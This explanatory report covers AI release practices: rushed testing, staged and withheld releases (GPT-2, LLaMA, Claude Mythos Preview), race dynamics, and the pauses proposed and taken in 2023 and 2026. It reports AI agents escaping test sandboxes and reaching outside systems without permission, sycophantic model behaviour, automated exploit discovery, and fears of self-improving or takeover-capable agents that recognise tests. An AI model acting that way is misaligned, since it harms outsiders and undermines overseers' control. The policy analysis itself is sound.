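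The Washington Post's report supports the claim about the week but doesn't mention Altman overruling anyone, and the complaint cites no source for that. The complaint also links the harm to GPT-4o's flattery. The April 2025 update came out two weeks after Raine's death, so it can't have contributed to it, though earlier versions may have flattered users too.

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed suits of their own. They allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless developers can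 show the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI pointed to its protections for young users and offered to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so their case depends largely on what OpenAI told the public about its testing. It would be harder to accuse a company of deception if it had tested briefly and said so.

### Late and missing system cards

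Companies describe their tests mainly in system cards, which Google and xAI call model cards. In 2023, several leading companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. They sometimes published a report only after the public was already using the model, or did not publish one at all.

| Model | Released | Report on its tests | The company's explanation |
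|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | May 2024 | August 2024 | None given at release |
| OpenAI's deep research tool | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | None given at release |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 | None given at release |

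A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is reasonable if the model had no dangerous abilities that earlier models lacked. But until the report is out, people have to trust the company. Google's explanation is weaker, because an experimental model can do as much harm as a finished one if the public can use it.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum testing time. An update like the one of April 2025 might not count as a substantial modification, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover flattery.

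### The case for releasing early

Supporters of iterative deployment argue that no laboratory can imagine everything millions of people will do with a model. Altman made this case in a 2025 interview quoted in the Florida complaint, saying that developers learn to build safe systems by deploying them "while the stakes are relatively low". The flattery episode partly supports him. OpenAI said it had learned how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. It also withdrew the update within days, as a company can do with software it runs on its own computers.

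ChatGPT's release is the best example of how releasing a product early can help find its faults. People found many ways to get false or forbidden answers from it, and OpenAI used what it learned to improve a stronger model before releasing it. In the other cases, someone had usually noticed the fault before the launch or the accident. Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, a Bing user had complained about Sidney, and OpenAI's own testers had doubts about the update. Early release is a poor way to find faults if the company doesn't act on the warnings it already has.

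The argument also depends on who bears the risk. Bing's users could close the chat window, but Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's test. A company can restore an older version of a model, but it can't undo what people have already done on the newer version's advice.

Tests before release can endanger outsiders too. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the agents that had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment that summer. They accused the company of failing to confirm that the environment was isolated. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that month that Anthropic had stopped testing its own AI on cybersecurity problems after similar breaches. Stopping prevents further accidents, but it leaves the company knowing less about what its next model can do. OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model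 because hackers might use it.

### Signs that a company is squeezing its tests

Most of the warning signs in these cases were visible only to staff.

| Sign | Example | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The company plans the launch before testers have the final version | GPT-4o | Staff |
| The launch comes just before a rival's | GPT-4o | Anyone |
| Managers remove a safeguard so that they can do more, and don't replace it | Uber's second operator | Staff |
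| A manager softens the reviewers' findings | Bard, though the manager disputes this | Staff |
| Users' good ratings outweigh expert testers' doubts | The April 2025 update | Staff |
| Complaints from an early trial are still valid at launch | Bing | Staff, and anyone who read the support forum |
| The report on the tests comes after the launch | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | Anyone |

Public signs of rushed testing are weak evidence on their own, since a company may have chosen its launch date for other reasons, or tested thoroughly and written up the results slowly. Companies could give outsiders better evidence by stating in each system card how many days testers had with the final version of the model.

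## Whether to publish or release, and to whom

Once a company has tested a model, it has to decide how much of it to release, and to whom. The weights matter most, because anyone who has them can run, study and retrain the model and remove its safeguards. A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model without giving them that control.

| Choice | What outsiders can check | What rivals gain | What control the developer keeps |
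|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Almost everything, including the weights | A free copy to build on | None over copies already downloaded |
| Staged release | Smaller or earlier versions first, the full model later | The same copy, some months later | It can stop before the next stage |
| Access through the company's servers | The model's answers, but not its workings | Answers they can imitate | It can filter requests and cut off users |
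| Access for selected users | What those users are free to report | Very little | A great deal, unless someone leaks the model |
| No release | Only what the company publishes about it | The knowledge that such a model is possible | Complete, unless someone steals it |

A leak can make a model public before its developer planned to release it. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

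When a company gives access only to selected users, testers may hesitate to publish unflattering results because they depend on the company for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes that a neutral board choose the early users.

### GPT-2, released in four steps

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and GPT-2 could continue almost any opening for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, spam and fraudulent messages. OpenAI published a paper and a version less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. It called this an experiment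 and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion.

| Size (parameters, the numbers that make up the weights) | Released | What OpenAI had found or published by then |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | The paper describing GPT-2 |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Its judgement that many groups could already train a similar model, and sample texts for building detectors |
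| 774 million | August 2019 | News that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | A detector, and a final report on misuse |

Researchers at four universities studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, tested how credible readers found the model's news stories. OpenAI reported in August that when a person picked out the best samples, 72% of one group of readers judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

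The second experiment had no human editor. Three versions of GPT-2 each wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Some readers noticed errors but excused them because the story seemed plausible. Several suspected fake news, but none wrote that they thought a machine was the author.

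The difference between the last two scores wasn't statistically significant, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release the largest model. That was sensible once the second-largest was public, but the result didn't show that the second-largest was safe. Each step in a staged release can look small even when the steps add up to a large change.

Text from larger models was harder to detect. OpenAI's simplest detector correctly classified 88% of texts when the machine-written half came from the smallest model, but only 74% when it came from the largest. A better detector reached about 95%. OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If 100 of 10,000 posts came from a machine, a detector with 95% accuracy would catch 95 of them but also wrongly flag 495 posts written by people. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag about 10.

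The Middlebury Institute's terrorism researchers trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts. The copies soon wrote propaganda that fitted each ideology, and an existing detector missed most of it. But the detector almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged posts from one group would be grounds for suspecting that the group was using machine-written text.

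OpenAI therefore had evidence that people could misuse GPT-2 and that others would struggle to notice. It also monitored public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing it, most of whom had little technical knowledge, but found no working code for it. It couldn't observe skilled criminals or states this way, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. In November OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

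By then OpenAI's decision was partly irrelevant, because two students at Brown University had published their own model of similar size in August, partly to prove that they could. OpenAI's example persuaded several other developers to be careful. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a similar model but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of its model Grover.

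### Publicity or precedent?

Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI's own findings partly support the complaint about publicity. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the forum discussions of misuse to press coverage of the announcement, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. The complaint about checking was also fair. Until November, scientists who wanted to test the full model had to train their own or sign an agreement with OpenAI. Its partners had to submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and they needed its approval to publish. OpenAI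 could refuse only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as unsafe.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that researchers would need precedents for handling high-stakes AI work, and that if none existed, someone had to create them. This explains why OpenAI kept to its schedule after others had released larger models. But OpenAI did not follow the precedent with its next model, GPT-3, which it offered in June 2020 only through its servers, where it could charge for access and cut off anyone who misused it.

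The harm OpenAI feared did not appear in 2019. The most likely explanation seems to be that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing, though the delay may instead have given people time to prepare, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI found that getting consistently convincing text still took a lot of human supervision, and no wave of abuse followed the Brown students' release. Holding back the largest version from August to November therefore probably prevented little. The earlier months are harder to judge, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

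OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse but expected it too soon. In May 2024 it reported that five covert influence campaigns had used its later, much better models to write posts and articles.

### Google keeps Meena and LaMDA inside

Google had a capable chatbot nearly three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers published a paper on Meena, which human raters found more sensible and specific than other chatbots. Google did not release a public demo while it studied the risks. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had repeatedly refused to let outside researchers try Meena or to add it to Google's voice assistant, because it did not meet their standards for safety and fairness. Google announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and kept it internal too.

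Two of Meena's main creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google also lost its head start with the public to ChatGPT. After declaring its "code red", it rushed to release Bard, which at first ran on a version of LaMDA. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought both men back.

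Secrecy also made it hard to settle a Google engineer's claim that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Blake Lemoine made the claim publicly in June 2022. Google said the evidence was against it and dismissed him the next month, but independent researchers had no access to the model and could not examine the claim themselves.

What happened at Character.AI suggests that Google's caution was reasonable. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. Google could withhold its model, but it couldn't stop the people who had built it from using their knowledge elsewhere, so the public got a similar product from a younger company with less experience of protecting users.

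### Galactica and the LLaMA leak

Meta trained Galactica on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other sources, and released it on 15 November 2022 as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopedia articles. Users soon found that it invented papers and credited them to real scientists, and that it would write a serious-looking history of bears in space. Meta closed the public demonstration after about three days but left the weights available to researchers.

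ChatGPT appeared two weeks later and succeeded even though it also invented references. OpenAI had presented it as an early test of a general chatbot, while Meta had recommended Galactica for science, where false references are especially damaging. Meta could withdraw the Galactica demonstration quickly because it ran on the company's own servers. Meta might have avoided the episode by asking a few dozen scientists to try the model first.

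On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. Within about a week someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. Programmers soon ran the smallest version on laptops, and a Stanford group turned it into an assistant somewhat like ChatGPT for less than $600. Meta tried to have copies taken down but could not remove them all. In July Meta published the weights of Llama 2, free for most commercial uses.

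Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open models let organisations protect their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Scientists can also study open weights directly, and speakers of languages with little written text can adapt them. Opponents argued that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards by retraining it. In 2023 researchers removed most of Llama 2's safety training for under $200.

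Both sides can be right, since the danger depends on what a model adds to what people can already do. A developer can estimate this before publishing. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It judged that even this copy fell short of its High capability threshold, and published the weights. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly.

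### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain how they tested the company's new model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a security flaw, and left it to work. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration of the attack. A second copy of the model then discarded real but trivial findings.

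Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any computer running the system by connecting to it. The thousand runs that included this discovery cost under $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning.

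Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, announced on 7 April 2026, gave defenders access to the model and withheld it from the public. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million of free use. It expected powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools had, but feared that attackers would benefit first if companies released the models carelessly.

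In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) called the restriction a reasonable trade-off. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, pointed out that one private company now held powerful attacks on almost every well-known program. Platformer added that this made the model's weights more tempting to steal. Futurism reported that within weeks Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to the model.

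Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and outsiders could check little at first because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a document, but once the company publishes the document, anyone can confirm that it existed when the fingerprint was published. Users provided better evidence. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

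### The government's part, and wider access

Federal officials were trying to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk, but by mid-April the White House was discussing how agencies could use Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the National Security Agency already had access.

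At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons, security and a worry that new users would leave too little computing power for the government. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". Unlike the security objection, which was about how many people could use the model to attack, the capacity objection was about who got to use it first.

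Access widened in steps over the next five months:

- On 2 June, after weeks of work with the government, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water and healthcare among the industries it added.
- On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners, according to the website mythos.one. Fable 5 passed risky requests to an older model. The US government then issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both.
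- On 1 September Fable 5.1 went on general sale. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that it is the same model as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is only for vetted organisations.
- On 6 October Anthropic opened three levels of access for security professionals, depending on their work.

Selling one model with two sets of safeguards lets the public use most of its abilities while defenders use the rest, but this depends on the safeguards holding. In late May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a release, and it released Fable 5 less than three weeks later.

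### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The head start helped defenders less than the number of discoveries suggests. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Many were in the partners' own software, which they could fix themselves, but open-source software often depends on a few volunteers. In its May update, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects and that 75 of these had fixes. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Counting flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance gives totals of 1,596 reported and 97 fixed, or about 6%.

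Anthropic noted that most reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes, but it admitted that the model was adding to the workload of people who were already overstretched. Later progress is hard to judge because the security company VulnCheck, reviewing Anthropic's public ledger after five months, found figures that did not reconcile, and the data still covered only a small fraction of the findings. Limiting access to the model gave projects more time, but many needed more people to make use of that time.

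### How long withholding can work

Withholding a model protects people only until someone else releases an equally capable one. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its earlier estimate was three months.

Such figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months.

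That leaves defenders little time. Under Anthropic's disclosure rules, up to 90 days can pass before a flaw is fixed and another 45 before the company publishes the details, about four and a half months in all. A four-month lead would run out before the details were published, and an eight-month lead would leave only about three and a half months to find a flaw, confirm it and report it. A theft of the weights would end the lead at once, which is one reason Anthropic put staff on security in November. Withholding the model may lengthen the lead a little, because rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

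Publishing a fix for a flaw in open-source software can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Turning a fix into an attack is easier than finding an unknown flaw, as Mythos Preview had done in April, but it means developers now have to deliver a fix to users almost as soon as they publish it.

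## Whether to slow down, alone or with rivals

Withholding a finished model gives other people a few months to prepare. A company that wants more time can delay building its next model, but its rivals may overtake it in the meantime. Whether it can risk waiting depends largely on how far ahead it is and how bad it thinks it would be if a rival won.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this problem into a simple mathematical form. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

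- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
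- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them. If e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose teams A and B have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, each knows the other's capability, and the enmity between them is 0.5. If A took every precaution, its score would be −0.1, and B could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. B would then expect a payoff of almost 0.7, compared with 0.5 if it let A win. B would therefore cut its precautions, and A would have to respond.

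A can stop cutting safety at 0.6. Its score is then 0.3, and B could beat it only by choosing a safety level below 0.3, for an expected payoff below 0.3. If B lets A win, B's expected payoff is half of 0.6, or 0.3, so B has no reason to go lower. A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. If the enmity in this example were 1, A's safety would drop to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would rise to 70%. If the enmity stayed at 0.5 but A's lead were 0.5 or more, A could take every precaution and still win.

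The formulas in the paper also give the average risk over all possible capabilities. These are the results when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capabilities | Chance of disaster if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

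More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, a disaster is also more likely when teams know where they stand relative to each other. A team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to do so, because each cut only slightly improves its chance of winning.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. In contrast to the 2013 result, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back. The two results are compatible because the teams in the 2013 model cannot cooperate and use information only to compete. When two firms are trying to slow down together, each needs to see whether the other is doing so. Fudenberg and Koh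 also find that firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that they left out uncertain information, changes during the race, and the possibility that some teams are more hostile to each other than others. The teams in their model also can't negotiate or steal from each other, and no government can stop them. The modeled race has one winner, whereas real companies have overtaken each other repeatedly. Every precaution in the model slows a team down, though some real safety work also makes a product better. The model is useful for showing how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still run a large risk of one, but these simplifications mean its percentages are not forecasts.

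*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to test a remedy. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to give away a large share of any extraordinary profits from AI, so the losers of the race lose less. If teams A and B have an enmity of 1 and both pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as winning, their enmity is effectively 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. The effect is smaller if they care less about the causes. In this version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. OpenAI's old cap on profits also sent the largest gains to a nonprofit, but it bound only OpenAI, which gave it up in 2025.

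### What rivals need in order to cooperate

To Askell and colleagues, careful development is a collective action problem. Every company would prefer a world where all are careful, but each can gain by being less careful than the rest. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust. Each company expects the others to do their part.
- Shared upside. They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
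- Low exposure. A company that cooperates loses little if the others don't.
- Low advantage. A company gains little by cheating on the others.
- Shared downside. They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The more dangerous AI is, the more every company stands to lose from a race, which should make it easier for rivals to slow down together. But if the winner gains an enormous advantage, a company also risks more by trusting its rivals and has more to gain by cheating. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, so one careless move could lead to another.

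Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. Drug companies race to bring medicines to market, but they rarely sacrifice safety for speed because regulation and lawsuits make it expensive to sell an unsafe drug. Askell and colleagues thought AI companies could move closer to that situation by doing research together and opening more of their work to outside oversight. Agreements to slow down are legally riskier, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

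### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The promise would have let a careful leader slow down without worrying about OpenAI. But OpenAI kept the right to decide how close a rival was and whether it was trustworthy, and companies in a race are likely to disagree about both. A year later it began taking money from investors, who would not profit if it helped a competitor. In autumn 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, which in Karpf's view was winning the race.

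### The six-month pause that no lab took

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it called on governments to impose one if the developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook.

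No frontier lab announced a pause. The letter didn't specify how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, or who would check. A pause would also have restricted mostly OpenAI, because everyone else could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4. Sam Altman said in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may, for its own reasons, have come close to doing what the letter asked. Musk had registered a new AI company that March.

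Dario Amodei gave a different reason in September 2026. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but the letter also called for developers to agree on shared safety rules and help governments build up regulators and auditors, which they could have done with the models of 2023.

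*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme that, unlike the 2023 letter, specifies when a pause starts and ends. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting a safety threshold. But only public pressure enforces the simplest version, and a company that finds a dangerous capability has to tell its competitors.

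### From pausing to pacing

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic asked for a mechanism that would let AI developers around the world pause together. No frontier lab had explicitly done this before, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight, a process called recursive self-improvement. As evidence, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced the results in one research benchmark about 20% of the time in 2024 and had all but solved it 15 months later. It also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that take people at least 16 hours.

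In July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 names when Axios reported on it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or promise one, which probably helped persuade senior people to sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, among the signatories. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

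People who support pacing don't necessarily want the same thing. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast to go, and slowing down when faster progress would overwhelm institutions. Leicht thinks this is better than a pause, which might leave the country in a worse position when it ends, but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Until someone defines pacing, opponents can attack measures nobody has proposed, and supporters can promise benefits it might not bring.

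### The halts of 2026

The petition said that no lab could slow down on its own because of "intense competitive pressure". Within the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic each briefly slowed down on its own.

Both of OpenAI's halts came after its AI agents got out of restricted environments and reached outside systems without permission. Similar incidents had occurred at Anthropic, but Amodei said none of them had caused the company's delay.

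| | OpenAI, from July | OpenAI, from September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An attack by its agents on outside companies | Unauthorised internet access on 20 September | No incident; a wish for higher standards |
| Scope | Training of frontier models | Training and testing of its newest models, and some internal use of them | The start of pretraining for the next model |
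| Length | Unclear, but in force on 18 August | Open-ended when announced on 25 September | At least six weeks, until January |
| Cost | Resources moved to safety work | Delay, and the loss of one training run | Delay, and more than 100 technical staff moved |
| Condition for resuming | Unclear | Confidence in additional safeguards | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |

Altman told reporters that the July incident was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. Training had restarted by 20 September, when the second incident occurred during a training run.

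OpenAI considered the September incident less serious than July's. But it stopped training, testing and some other internal work on its newest models, and decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for software developers kept running, so the halt didn't immediately reduce its sales. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to pause again as new problems emerged. Stopping for a less serious incident suggests that OpenAI had become more cautious since July, but the company set no public test of whether the new safeguards were good enough.

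Anthropic had taken smaller steps earlier in the year. 北京商报 reports that after Anthropic had its own incidents in testing, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and suspended non-essential training. In November it moved people who work directly on making models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) says they came from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). The pretraining delay did not affect models already on sale, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new ones.

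Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research on making future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait gives staff time to examine a model before it helps design the next one, but afterwards the model can speed up research as much as it would have without the wait.

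### How much time six weeks buys

Anthropic's six-week delay is only 6% to 12% of the extra time Amodei wanted. In September he wrote that another year or two before AI reached critical levels, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also feared that in 6 to 12 months a misaligned group of AI agents might be able to take over computers across the internet, so even a small improvement in alignment could matter if it came in time.

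The delay is also fairly small compared with the lead Anthropic has claimed. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models an average of four months behind, and the delay would use up about a third of that gap.

These figures may understate how much Anthropic loses by delaying, because the nearest rival matters most. OpenAI released a new flagship model about two weeks before Anthropic announced its delay, and Anthropic may lead OpenAI by a few weeks at most, or not at all. Also, if AI now lets researchers make two years of progress in one, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay used to.

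However, a late start doesn't have to delay the release by the same amount. Pretraining is only the first stage, and Anthropic could save time later or keep improving its existing models, so outsiders can't measure how much the delay slows its progress by counting weeks.

### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pacing AI by a measure called pretraining loss. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. If p were always one half, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity, which is the same measure on a different scale, would be 2.

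Pachocki expected further transformative abilities when the loss reached about 0.68 to 0.7, though he didn't know what they would be. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his proposal that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once people can understand and monitor AI well enough. The condition might be having a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning. Pachocki thought existing checks would get worse as models improved, partly because models would recognise tests more often.

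Loss is an attractive measure because a company can track it early and without having to choose the right tests. A company that tests only for known dangers may miss a new one, but a large improvement in loss would still be a sign that the model had changed. Loss also reflects both better methods and more computing power. OpenAI published its own record, back to GPT-3.5, although this let competitors see where it stood.

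That record also shows the measure's main weakness, which is that it misses improvements made after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more useful over that time because of later training, especially in reasoning through problems. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit might constrain OpenAI more now. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was partly due to how OpenAI measured loss, and the company admitted that it had little test data.

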